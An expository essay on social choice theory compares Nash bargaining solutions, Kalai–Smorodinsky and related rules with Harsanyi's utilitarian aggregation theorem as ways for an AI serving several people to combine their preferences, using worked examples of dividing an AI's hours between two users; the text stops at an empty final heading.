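# Bargaining solutions versus utilitarian aggregation for AI systems that serve many people

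## What has to be decided when one AI serves many people?

An AI system that works for several people has to act on conflicting preferences. Two colleagues may share an AI research assistant, or a city may use one system to schedule its buses, and helping one person often leaves another worse off. Someone has to choose a rule that turns everyone's preferences into a single policy, meaning a plan for what the system does in each situation it may face. Economists and philosophers studied such rules long before AI existed, and the two families that matter most here are bargaining solutions and utilitarian aggregation.

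One family of methods comes from bargaining theory. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much the opportunity to make a deal should be worth to each of two people who can gain by cooperating. His answer, now called the Nash solution, is to measure what each person gains over having no deal, multiply the gains together, and pick the deal with the largest product. The other family is utilitarian. It multiplies each person's utility by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the policy with the largest total. Its best-known formal support is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. The two families disagree about whether it makes sense to say that a benefit is worth more to one person than to another. This disagreement depends on what "utility" means in this literature and what it leaves out.

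### Utility functions and their arbitrary units

A utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes a person prefers. If the numbers record only the order of those preferences, their averages are not meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. A coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats a toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second toss now averages 5 and wins.

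In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got more informative numbers by building the scale from choices between lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose a person likes Amsterdam least as a holiday destination, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. We offer her a lottery that sends her to Cardiff if she wins and Amsterdam if she loses, and ask what chance of winning would make it exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If she answers 3/4, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. This is also the lottery's expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

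Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a function of this kind exists exactly when a person's preferences satisfy four axioms. She can compare any two prospects (completeness). If she likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, she likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). If she ranks a prospect between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is just as good to her (continuity). Mixing the same third prospect into two options in the same proportion does not change which of them she prefers (independence).

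Real people violate the last of these, independence. In a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised, many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The two choices differ only in 66% of cases, where both options pay $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second, so independence requires the same preference in both. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function fits someone who chooses this way. Both the Nash solution and the weighted sum take such functions as input, so both assume somewhat idealised people.

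Even for the idealised person, the numbers are partly a matter of convention. Amsterdam and Cardiff were put at 0 and 1, but they could have been put at 1 and 5. Bangkok would then have to be at 4, and the new function, which is four times the old one plus one, would describe exactly the same preferences. In general, if u represents a person's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, and neither is more correct.

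Changing the scale of a person's utility never changes the relative sizes of her own gains. Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that if a person gains more by moving from A to A′ than by moving from B to B′, this means she prefers a coin toss between A′ and B to a coin toss between B′ and A. An observer can check this by offering her the two tosses.

### Comparing levels and comparing gains

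No such check exists between two people. Suppose you and I rank the three cities in the same order and both answer 3/4. Sending me to Cardiff and you to Bangkok may still do more or less good in total than the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Cardiff might be my dream holiday and only the least bad option for you, even if all our choices among lotteries match.

Interpersonal comparisons, which compare one person's utility with another's, can be about levels or gains. A comparison of levels is about how well off people are, such as whether Ana in one situation is at least as well off as Ben in another. A comparison of gains is about changes, such as whether moving Ana from one situation to another helps her twice as much as some other move helps Ben. In Harsanyi's example of a comparison of gains, a man who cannot use his ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which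 friend to give it to. He is asking who would enjoy the concert most, and that may not be the friend who is happiest to begin with.

Different rules require different comparisons between people. Utilitarianism requires comparing gains, since adding people's utilities makes sense only if they are all in the same unit. It doesn't require comparing levels, because adding 50 to all of Ben's utilities would raise every policy's total by 50 and leave their ranking unchanged. The maximin principle associated with John Rawls judges a society by its worst-off member, so it requires comparing levels to identify that person, but it doesn't require comparing the sizes of gains.

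The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the comparability of gains in terms of which rescalings leave the information unchanged. If gains are not comparable, each person i has a private scale, so uᵢ can be replaced by aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ with a different aᵢ for each person. If gains are comparable, everyone must have the same multiplier (auᵢ + bᵢ), though the added constants can still differ. The weighted sum needs this common multiplier, while the Nash solution, at least on its face, needs only the private scales.

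Harsanyi argues that anyone who accepts comparisons of levels and von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities must also accept comparisons of gains. If Ana is exactly as well off in A as Ben is in B, and exactly as well off in A′ as Ben is in B′, then her gain from A to A′ equals his gain from B to B′. This equality fixes the ratio between the units of their utility scales, which makes all their other gains comparable.

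Economists have long disagreed about whether such a match can be justified. Lionel Robbins argued influentially in 1932 that comparisons of this kind have no scientific meaning, because nobody has access to another person's mind. Harsanyi thinks economists greatly exaggerated this problem for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. He says we make mistakes about other people, especially people from a very different background, but the possibility of error doesn't make a judgement meaningless. He concedes some hard cases, such as admirers of an esoteric art form whose professed delight an outsider cannot assess.

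### What the AI can do, and what happens without agreement

Both rules choose from the same feasible set. Each policy the AI could follow would give each person some utility, so it can be plotted as a point with one coordinate per person. The feasible set is the collection of all these points. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes the same step for negotiations between people. Representing situations this way discards their physical details, so two situations that produce the same points count as the same problem, which some critics of the theory object to.

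The feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it, because the AI may randomise. In an example from Kıbrıs, a couple disagree about whether to spend Sunday in the park or at the movies. They can agree to toss a coin, and each person's expected utility is then the average of what the park and the movies would give them. A biased coin reaches any other point on the line between the two. Randomising matters most when the thing at stake cannot be split. Nash himself accepted that a fair bargain could be an agreement to draw lots, after which only one of the two people ends up with anything.

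Convexity also guarantees that the Nash solution is unique. Suppose one policy gives two people gains of 1 and 4, and another gives them gains of 4 and 1, so the product is 4 under both. An even lottery between the policies gives each person an expected gain of 2.5, which raises the product to 6.25, so neither policy was the Nash solution.

The feasible set includes a disagreement point, which is the utility each person gets if they adopt no common policy. In Kıbrıs's main example, a country negotiating to join the European Union, disagreement means that the country stays out and the old tariffs remain. An agreement needs every party's consent, so any one of them can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. It is hard to decide where the disagreement point lies for people who share an AI, but comparing the two rules only requires that somebody has settled it.

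Almost everyone also accepts the Pareto condition, which requires the group to prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. The condition rules out little besides waste. When people divide something that all of them want, every division that uses the whole of it satisfies the condition, including one that gives it all to a single person. The condition is also less compelling when people agree for incompatible reasons. *Social Choice Theory* mentions a duel that both parties want to fight because each overestimates his own chance of winning. This problem does not arise with lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts.

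### The two rules

The utilitarian rule picks the feasible policy that maximises the weighted sum

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is a positive weight fixed in advance. The weights and the units do one job between them. If someone multiplies all of Ben's utilities by ten, the rule goes on choosing the same policy only if Ben's weight falls to a tenth of what it was. So "give everyone equal weight" is not yet an instruction, because it says nothing until somebody has decided what counts as one unit for each person. The disagreement point does not appear in the formula, and subtracting it would only take the same constant off every total.

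The Nash solution picks the feasible policy that maximises the Nash product

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

where dᵢ is person i's utility at the disagreement point. The choice is restricted to policies that leave nobody below that point, a necessary precaution, since two losses multiplied together make a positive number. A change of scale has no effect here. The added constant b appears in both uᵢ and dᵢ and cancels, and the multiplier a comes out in front, where it enlarges the product of every policy in the same proportion. This property, scale invariance, is one of the axioms from which Nash derived the rule.

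Nash illustrated his bargaining solution with two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine small objects between them and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 20 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Maximizing the unweighted sum of their gains would leave the ball with Bill, who values it at 2 while Jack values it at 1. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but Jack would gain at most 4. Nash remarks that the utility functions in the example are "to be regarded as arbitrary". Rescaling either person's utilities doesn't change which trade his solution selects, but it can change which trade maximizes the sum, because the extra unit of total gain exists only if Bill's units and Jack's are the same size.

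### Ana and Ben

The two rules nearly agree in that barter, but they differ much more in a simpler case. An AI has 100 hours of work a week to divide between Ana and Ben. If they do not agree on a common policy, neither gets anything, so the disagreement point is zero for both. Each hour of the AI's work gives Ana 1 unit of utility or Ben 3. The feasible set is a triangle whose corners, written as (Ana's utility, Ben's utility), are (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 300).

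Let h be the number of hours Ana gets. With equal weights, the sum is h + 3(100 − h), or 300 − 2h. Each hour Ana gets lowers the total by 2, so the utilitarian rule gives Ben all 100 hours, for a total of 300. The Nash product is h × 3(100 − h), which is zero if either person gets everything and highest, at 7,500, if Ana gets 50 hours. The Nash solution therefore splits the week evenly, giving Ana 50 units and Ben 150, for a total of 200.

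If we rescale Ben's utilities so that an hour is worth 1 to him, every split of the hours gives the same sum, and the utilitarian rule ranks them all equally. If we rescale them so that an hour is worth one half, the rule gives the whole week to Ana. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 hours in every case. Kıbrıs has a close parallel in the accession talks. When the Union's payoff falls one-for-one with the tariff and the candidate's rises one-for-one with it, the Nash solution sets the tariff at one half. Doubling the Union's payoffs doesn't change that tariff, but the unweighted sum, which was the same at every tariff before the doubling, is now highest at a tariff of zero.

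Ben's behaviour cannot settle which scale is right. His utility is proportional to his hours, so he is indifferent between 50 hours for certain and a coin toss for 100 or none, whether an hour counts as 3, 1 or 0.5 units of utility. Ana is indifferent too, and an AI that watched them both choose among lotteries over their own hours would see identical behaviour.

If an hour of the AI's work really does three times as much good for Ben as for Ana, the even split gives up a third of the good the AI could have done. If the 3 only reflects the scale on which somebody wrote down Ben's preferences, the utilitarian rule gives him the whole week, and Ana nothing, because of a choice of units.

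## How does Nash's solution choose without comparing people's utilities?

Nash wrote down conditions that a fair bargain between two people should meet, then proved that the only rule that meets them all is to maximise the product of their gains. You can check every condition without knowing whether one person's gain is larger than the other's.

### Four axioms

Nash idealised the two bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then asked which point of the feasible set they could both expect to reach.

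Nash's axioms include the Pareto condition and symmetry. Symmetry requires that the two people get the same utility if they are interchangeable, meaning that the feasible set contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b). Nash took this to express their equal skill at bargaining.

Scale invariance is also an axiom, though Nash did not number it among his assumptions. He set both people's utilities to zero at the outcome without a deal, noted that anyone could still multiply either utility function by a positive number, and treated all the resulting graphs as representing the same problem. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (Freixas, Hoerl and Zwicker, 2023) explains the axiom with two bargainers, Sarah and Piotr. What Sarah gets should not depend on the unit in which Piotr reports his utility.

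The remaining axiom is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a rule selects a policy and some of the other policies then become unavailable, the rule must still select the same policy. Nash argued that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to promise each other not to pursue certain other bargains. The promise reduces their options but doesn't change which bargain is fair. The axiom is unrelated to the independence axiom for lotteries. It also differs from the condition of the same name in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, though people have often confused the two.

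Freixas and colleagues call the Pareto condition and symmetry innocuous, because every reasonable solution satisfies them. Scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives are the axioms that separate Nash's solution from its competitors.

### Why only the product satisfies them

To follow the proof with Ana and Ben, suppose Ana now has only 60 hours of work a week for the AI, so she can use at most 60 of the 100 hours. The Nash product is still highest when each person gets 50 hours, which is the point (50, 150). We need to show that any rule satisfying the four axioms must choose this point.

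The first step is to divide all of Ana's utilities by 50 and all of Ben's by 150, so that the point becomes (1, 1). Scale invariance means this change of units cannot affect which policy the rule chooses. It doesn't change where the product is highest either, because multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant a multiplies every product by a: u₁ × (a × u₂) = a × (u₁ × u₂). In the new units, the corners of the feasible set are (0, 0), (0, 2), (1.2, 0.8) and (1.2, 0). The 3 units that an hour was worth to Ben no longer appear, and no later step uses them.

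In the new units, no feasible point has coordinates that add up to more than 2. To see why this holds for any convex set, suppose there were a feasible point (1 + x, 1 + y) with x + y greater than zero. A lottery that gives this point with a small probability p, and (1, 1) otherwise, is also feasible. Its product is

(1 + px)(1 + py) = 1 + p(x + y) + p²xy.

When p is small enough, the last term is tiny compared with the middle one, so the product is greater than 1. But the highest product of any feasible point is 1, at (1, 1). So no feasible point lies above the line u₁ + u₂ = 2.

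This feasible set is not symmetric, since Ben can reach 2 and Ana only 1.2. Nash therefore drew a square around it, with one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 and the rest below that line. The square is symmetric between the two people and contains every feasible point. If the square were the feasible set, symmetry would require both people to get the same utility, and the Pareto condition would rule out every such point below the line, leaving only (1, 1).

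Now remove everything in the square that was not in the original feasible set. The point (1, 1) is still available, so by irrelevant alternatives it is still the choice. Converting back to the old units gives (50, 150), or 50 hours each. (The multipliers 1/50 and 1/150 are the equalising weights, under which this same point also has the highest weighted sum.)

Nash's solution doesn't need the Pareto condition. Alvin Roth showed in 1977 that it is enough to assume that both people gain something. If a rule chose a wasteful point, strictly inside the feasible set, we could shrink the whole set slightly towards the disagreement point and the chosen point would still lie within it. By irrelevant alternatives the choice would stay where it was, but by scale invariance it would move towards the disagreement point with the rest of the set. Both can hold only if the choice is the disagreement point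 itself, which contradicts the assumption that both people gain.

### More people, unequal weights and logarithms

With n people, the rule maximises the product of all n gains. The proof works as before, with the line replaced by the points whose coordinates add up to n. But with three or more people, some may do better by leaving together. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies compromises among agents who have different goals and cannot communicate, and shows that the Nash solution is sometimes unstable for this reason. Suppose an AI could do 90 hours of work for three people in the same position, or 80 hours for Ana and Ben if they dropped the third. The Nash solution gives each of the three 30 hours, but Ana and Ben could have 40 each. That option does not affect the Nash solution, because the disagreement point only describes what happens when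 nobody cooperates.

Dropping symmetry gives a weighted version, which maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ.

If Ana's weight is twice Ben's, perhaps because she represents two departments and he represents one, she gets two thirds of the 100 hours. Measuring Ben's utility in a different unit doesn't require changing these weights, as it would in a utilitarian sum.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged:

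w₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + w₂ log(u₂ − d₂) + … + wₙ log(uₙ − dₙ).

In this form, changing the unit of one person's utility only adds a constant to that person's term. The rule weighs one person's gain against another's by percentages. Suppose Ana has 20 hours and Ben 80. Moving one hour to Ana raises her gain by 5% and lowers Ben's by 1.25%, so the product goes up. Further transfers raise it until each has 50 hours, where an hour is 2% of either person's gain. Percentages are the same in any unit, so the AI can calculate this without knowing whether an hour is worth 3 units to Ben or half a unit.

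*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) shows why the logarithm is hard to avoid. If a rule satisfies a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, along with efficiency and continuity, it always picks the top available point in one fixed ranking of utility points. Scale invariance means that the ranking of any two points stays the same if Ana's gain doubles in both. Doubling her gain adds the same amount to its logarithm at each point. So when points are written as logarithms of gains, their ranking stays the same if the same amounts are added to both, and a theorem of Bruno de Finetti implies that such a ranking orders points by a weighted sum of those logarithms.

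Nakada and Nakamura also doubt that a group should always have a single ranking. In their example, one outcome is equal but gives everyone little, and another is unequal but has a high total. A group that cannot rank them might accept both. Then a third outcome appears that is better for everyone than the equal one but still has a lower total than the unequal one. It seems natural to replace the equal outcome with the improved one and keep the unequal one, but the usual axiom requires the old equal outcome to remain acceptable if the unequal one does. Weakening the axiom gives a family of rules that often return several acceptable policies. Under some of these rules, a change is an improvement only if it raises every one of several weighted Nash products. Such a rule suits a group that cannot settle on one set of weights, but an AI that has to act would still need some way to choose among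 the acceptable policies.

### Measuring from a common bad state

In a negotiation, gains are measured from what people would have without a deal. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, adapted Nash's product of gains to ranking alternatives for a whole society. They assume an "origin", one of the worst states for every individual, and measure everyone's gains from there. They list rationality criteria that a reasonable ranking should satisfy and prove that their function satisfies them.

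This can change the allocation considerably. Suppose that without the AI's help, Ana is already 40 units above the common worst state and Ben is in it. If Ana gets h hours, the product is (h + 40) × 3(100 − h), which is highest when h is 30. Ben now gets 70 hours because he starts from a worse position, whereas measuring from the no-deal outcome gave them 50 each. The factor of 3 still makes no difference. To use this ranking, someone must identify a state that is among the worst for everyone, which is harder for a large and varied population than for two colleagues.

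### Replacing utility numbers with the risk of breakdown

The Nash solution can be defined without utility numbers, so it doesn't depend on multiplying two people's utilities, which have no common unit. In 1992 Ariel Rubinstein, Zvi Safra and William Thomson gave a definition that refers only to the possible agreements, the outcome if there is no agreement, and each person's preferences among lotteries over these. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) follow this approach in *The Nash Solution*, a chapter of their game theory textbook, and see the product of utilities as merely a technical device with no straightforward interpretation of its own.

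The Nash solution is the agreement for which every credible objection has an answer. A person objects to a proposed agreement by demanding a different one and backing up the demand with a step that might end the negotiations. The objection is credible only if the person would rather take that risk to get the agreement they demand than accept the proposed one. The other person can answer if, facing the same risk, they would rather insist on the proposed agreement than give in.

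In the original problem, Ana can use all 100 hours and both people care only about their expected number of hours. The proposal is 50 hours each, and Ana demands 60. Her threat is credible only if the talks have more than a 5/6 chance of surviving, because below that she would expect fewer than the 50 hours the proposal gives her. Ben can accept 40 hours for certain, or insist on 50 and risk the talks failing. Insisting is at least as good for him if the chance of survival is 4/5 or more. Any credible threat from Ana meets that condition, so Ben can always respond by insisting on 50.

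A proposal of 60 hours for Ana and 40 for Ben fails the same test. Ben can demand 50 hours and create an 18% risk of breakdown, because an 82% chance of 50 hours is worth 41 to him, which is better than 40. If Ana insists on her 60, she expects 49.2 hours, so she does better to accept 50.

The link with the product takes one step. Set both people's utilities to zero at the no-deal outcome, and let x* be the proposal and x Ana's demand. Ana's threat is credible only if the chance of survival exceeds u₁(x*)/u₁(x), and Ben can answer if the chance is at least u₂(x)/u₂(x*). Ben can always answer if Ana's threshold is at least as high as his, and multiplying out gives

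u₁(x*) × u₂(x*) ≥ u₁(x) × u₂(x).

Each ratio involves only one person's utilities, so the units cancel. The result is a probability, which an observer could find by offering that person lotteries. Osborne and Rubinstein's version needs no axiom of scale invariance, since there are no units to change. The Pareto condition, symmetry and a form of irrelevant alternatives are enough. Their form of irrelevant alternatives keeps the set of agreements fixed and changes someone's preferences. If Ana becomes more afraid of risking a deal to get more than her current share, and her attitude to smaller shares stays the same, the outcome must not change. They still call this axiom the most problematic of the ones they use.

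Bargainers can also reach the Nash solution without anyone calculating it. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns making offers, and after each rejection there is a probability α that the talks end for good. In equilibrium Ana, who goes first, asks for 100/(2 − α) hours, which is about 52.6 if α is 10% and 50.25 if it is 1%, and Ben accepts at once. As α shrinks towards zero, the agreement approaches the Nash solution, and Osborne and Rubinstein prove that this holds in general. They also describe a procedure, due to J. V. Howard, that leads to the Nash solution exactly, even if the person running it knows nobody's preferences. Ana names an agreement. Ben names another, and a probability that the process continues. If it continues, Ana chooses between Ben's agreement and a lottery that gives her own with that same probability and no deal otherwise. If Ana opens by asking for 60 hours, Ben's best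 reply is an even split with a 5/6 chance of continuing, which leaves her worse off than if she had asked for 50. This only works if Ana and Ben know each other's preferences, which is a lot to expect of the many users of one AI system.

The risk-based definition shows that the Nash solution depends on people's attitudes to risk. Suppose Ben becomes cautious, so that 25 hours for certain is as good to him as a coin toss for 100 or nothing (his utility is now the square root of his hours). Ana can now demand 60 hours with a 15% risk of breakdown, and he would rather concede than take that risk. The Nash solution moves to about 67 hours for Ana and 33 for Ben. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that a person never does better by being more risk-averse in this sense, and they regard the result as a test of whether the theory fits intuition. It fits well enough as a prediction about haggling, but it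 is less appealing as a way for an AI to divide its time, because Ben's need for help has not changed and nobody is threatening him.

### Two rivals

Most criticism of Nash's axioms concerns the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Thomson (1994, quoted by Nakada and Nakamura) asked about cases where the lost options were mostly good for one person, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" Ana's limit of 60 hours is such a case. It lowers her best possible result from 100 hours to 60 and leaves Ben's at 100, yet the Nash solution still gives them 50 each.

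Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two people, but not the same one as Nash's. Their rule gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain each could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Once Ana can use only 60 hours, both get 62.5% of their best result, which is 37.5 hours for Ana and 62.5 for Ben. Units still cancel, because a person's gain and their best possible gain are in the same unit. In place of independence of irrelevant alternatives, they require monotonicity, which says that Ben must not end up worse off if his best available result improves or stays the same for every utility level Ana might get.

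The Nash solution breaks this requirement. Suppose an AI can choose a plan that gives Ana 0 and Ben 100, one that gives Ana 100 and Ben 0, or one that gives each of them 75, all in their own units. The Nash solution gives each of them 75. Then a plan that gives Ana 100 and Ben 70 becomes possible. Mixing it with the others raises the most Ben can get at every level of Ana's utility above zero, but the Nash solution switches to the new plan, and Ben drops from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule mixes the new plan with the one that gives Ben 100, and both get about 77. Ben therefore has a fair complaint against the Nash solution. In the 60-hour case, Ana has a fair complaint against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because she loses 12.5 hours for being unable to use hours she wasn't going to get anyway.

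Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations: Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gave up scale invariance instead. A proportional rule fixes the ratio between people's gains in advance, then makes the gains as large as the feasible set allows. The simplest ratio, one to one, gives everyone an equal gain. Kalai's rule keeps both independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, but a ratio between Ana's gain and Ben's means nothing until someone has decided how their units compare. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two groups of rules. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions use utilities as numbers without concrete meaning, while the equal-gain and utilitarian rules rely on utilities measuring something real, such as willingness to pay.

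The table shows how many of the 100 hours Ana gets under each rule.

| Rule | Ben's hour counts as 3 | Ben's hour counts as 1 | Ben's hour counts as ½ | Ben's hour counts as 3, Ana can use only 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50 | 50 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Equal gains | 75 | 50 | 33.3 | 60 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0 | any number | 100 | 0 |

In the last column, the equal-gains rule stops at 60 units each. Ben needs only 20 hours for that, and the rule leaves the other 20 idle, although he could use them, because giving them to him would make the gains unequal. In the first column, the equal-gains rule and the utilitarian rule are both based on an hour doing three times as much for Ben. The equal-gains rule gives Ana extra hours to make up for the difference, while the utilitarian rule gives all the hours to Ben.

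## Why does Harsanyi's theorem point to a weighted sum?

The utilitarian rule requires comparing Ana's units with Ben's, and it can leave one of them with no help at all. The main reason to accept it anyway is a theorem about groups that choose between lotteries, which Harsanyi (1955) published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. By then, adding up utilities had fallen out of favour. Economists who followed Vilfredo Pareto had attacked the idea that we can measure and compare utilities as the sum required. The economist Abram Bergson had suggested that social welfare could be any function of people's circumstances, chosen to suit one's own values. Harsanyi showed that a few conditions on how a group handles risk rule out almost all of those functions.

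### The conditions and the result

Take a fixed group of people, a set of outcomes, and all the lotteries over those outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The group's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If at least one person also finds it better, the group finds it better. (This is a strong form of the Pareto condition.)

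If all three hold, the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum. More exactly, whichever von Neumann–Morgenstern function uᵢ we use for each person, there are positive weights such that the group prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

w₁u₁(p) + … + wₙuₙ(p) > w₁u₁(q) + … + wₙuₙ(q),

where uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility from p. If an AI chooses on people's behalf, the group's ranking is the one the AI uses to choose.

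An AI that doesn't maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities can choose an option that everyone likes less. Suppose a designer dislikes lopsided results, so she has the AI add the square roots of Ana's and Ben's hours and maximise the expected total. Ana and Ben each care only about their expected number of hours. The AI can toss a coin and spend all 100 hours on the winner's project, or it can work on both projects, which wastes 20 hours on switching and leaves 40 hours each. Ana and Ben both prefer the toss, because they each expect 50 hours from it. But the AI chooses the split, because it scores the toss at 10 however the coin lands (√100 + √0) and the split at about 12.6 (√40 + √40). The split is worse for each of them by their own standard, so this conclusion doesn't require comparing Ana's welfare with Ben's.

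A weighted sum cannot make this mistake, since 50 hours each beats 40 hours each under any positive weights. The Nash solution doesn't make it either. It multiplies expected gains, so the toss scores 2,500 and the split scores 1,600. But it breaks the independence axiom. Giving the whole week to Ana or to Ben scores zero either way, so independence requires a coin toss between those two options to be no better than either, yet the toss scores 2,500. Anyone who ranks policies by the Nash product therefore has to reject the second of Harsanyi's conditions. Using the designer's square roots means rejecting the Pareto condition instead.

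### Why the trade-off has to be constant

The proof is easiest to follow with two people, Ana and Ben. Each lottery can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are their expected utilities. If two lotteries land on the same point, each person finds each lottery at least as good as the other, so by the Pareto condition the group must be indifferent between them. The group's ranking of lotteries therefore depends only on their points.

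Let P be a point in the middle of the feasible set. By the independence axiom, any lottery between two points better than P is also better than P, so the points better than P form a convex set. So do the points worse than P. Because these convex sets don't overlap, a straight line can separate them. The line must run through P, because the points just above and to the right of P are better for both people and the points just below and to the left are worse for both.

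The group must be indifferent between P and every other point on this line inside the feasible set. If some point Q on the line were better than P, then by continuity the points very close to Q would also be better than P. Some of those points are on the side of the line that contains no better points, which is a contradiction.

The indifference line must slope downwards, because otherwise the group would be indifferent between two points even though one was better for somebody and worse for nobody. Moving along the line therefore trades Ana's utility for Ben's at a fixed rate. If a gain of 1 unit for Ana exactly offsets a loss of 3 units for Ben, Ana's weight is three times Ben's. The rate is the same everywhere in the feasible set. If we mix both ends of a segment of the line with the same third point in the same proportion, the segment shrinks and moves but keeps its direction, and by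 independence its ends remain equally good. A ranking with straight, parallel indifference lines is a ranking by weighted sum. With more people, the lines become planes.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof without geometry that also shows where the weights come from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. The proof compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good. If two coconuts have a value of zero for the group, then the value of giving Ann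 an apple and Bob a strawberry is the value of the apple when Bob gets a coconut plus the value of the strawberry when Ann gets a coconut.

The group still has to decide how good it is for Ann to have a banana while Bob has a coconut. Suppose it assigns 0.4 to this outcome and 0.6 to the reverse, on a scale where two bananas are worth 1. If an apple is halfway up Ann's scale and a strawberry is 0.8 of the way up Bob's, the apple and strawberry together are worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The group could have chosen 0.9 and 0.1 instead, and the proof would still hold.

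This argument assumes that anything Ann might get can be combined with anything Bob might get. The philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983 that Harsanyi's proof relied on this assumption without mentioning it. Other proofs don't need it, but without it the weights may not be unique.

### What the theorem leaves open

*A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, by d'Aspremont and Mongin, lists three gaps in Harsanyi's original version and the condition that closes each one. One is that Harsanyi assumed only that the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is indifferent. A group that tried to make Ana as badly off as possible would satisfy this, with a negative weight for Ana. The stronger Pareto condition rules that out. Another is that the weights may not be unique. If Ana and Ben had identical preferences, equal weights and weights of nine to one would produce the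 same ranking. For the weights to be unique, each person must have a preference between some two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between.

A gap remains because the weights depend on which utility functions we happened to write down. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection in 1986, and Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain it in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*. As with Ben's units, rescaling a person's utilities means changing her weight to match, but a utilitarian's weights are supposed to stay the same whatever the utility functions turn out to be.

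Harsanyi considered one set of people with one set of preferences. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, instead considered a procedure that takes any possible set of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions and returns a group ranking. The procedure must satisfy the Pareto condition, and its rankings must always obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. How it ranks any two lotteries must depend only on the utilities people get from those two. Mongin proved that such a procedure uses the same weights for every set of utility functions. If we also require that it doesn't matter which person has which utilities, the weights must be equal.

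Equal weights have a definite meaning only if the utility functions are in a common unit before they enter the procedure. Mongin shows that, given his other conditions, requiring the group to obey independence is equivalent to requiring comparability of gains.

Many critics have concluded that the argument is circular, because it assumes the comparisons between people that it seems to deliver. The philosopher John Broome traced these comparisons to the assumption that the group can rank every pair of options. In some pairs, one option is better for Ana and worse for Ben, so a group that ranks every pair has already weighed one person's gain against the other's loss. Mongin doubts that any single premise contains the whole assumption, but he agrees that the premises together contain it. He thinks the theorem is still informative, because it shows that a group that makes such comparisons must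 make them in the utilitarian way.

Harsanyi compared the weights to probabilities. A rational person who bets behaves as if she assigned a probability to every event, even when she has too little evidence to justify one. Similarly, a rational and impartial decision-maker behaves as if she compared people's utilities. If an AI's choices satisfy the theorem's conditions, it has weights even if its designers never discussed them, and they would do better to choose the weights deliberately.

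The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't cover people who disagree about how likely the outcomes are. Such people may prefer the same option because of incompatible beliefs, as the two duellists do.

### Do the numbers measure welfare?

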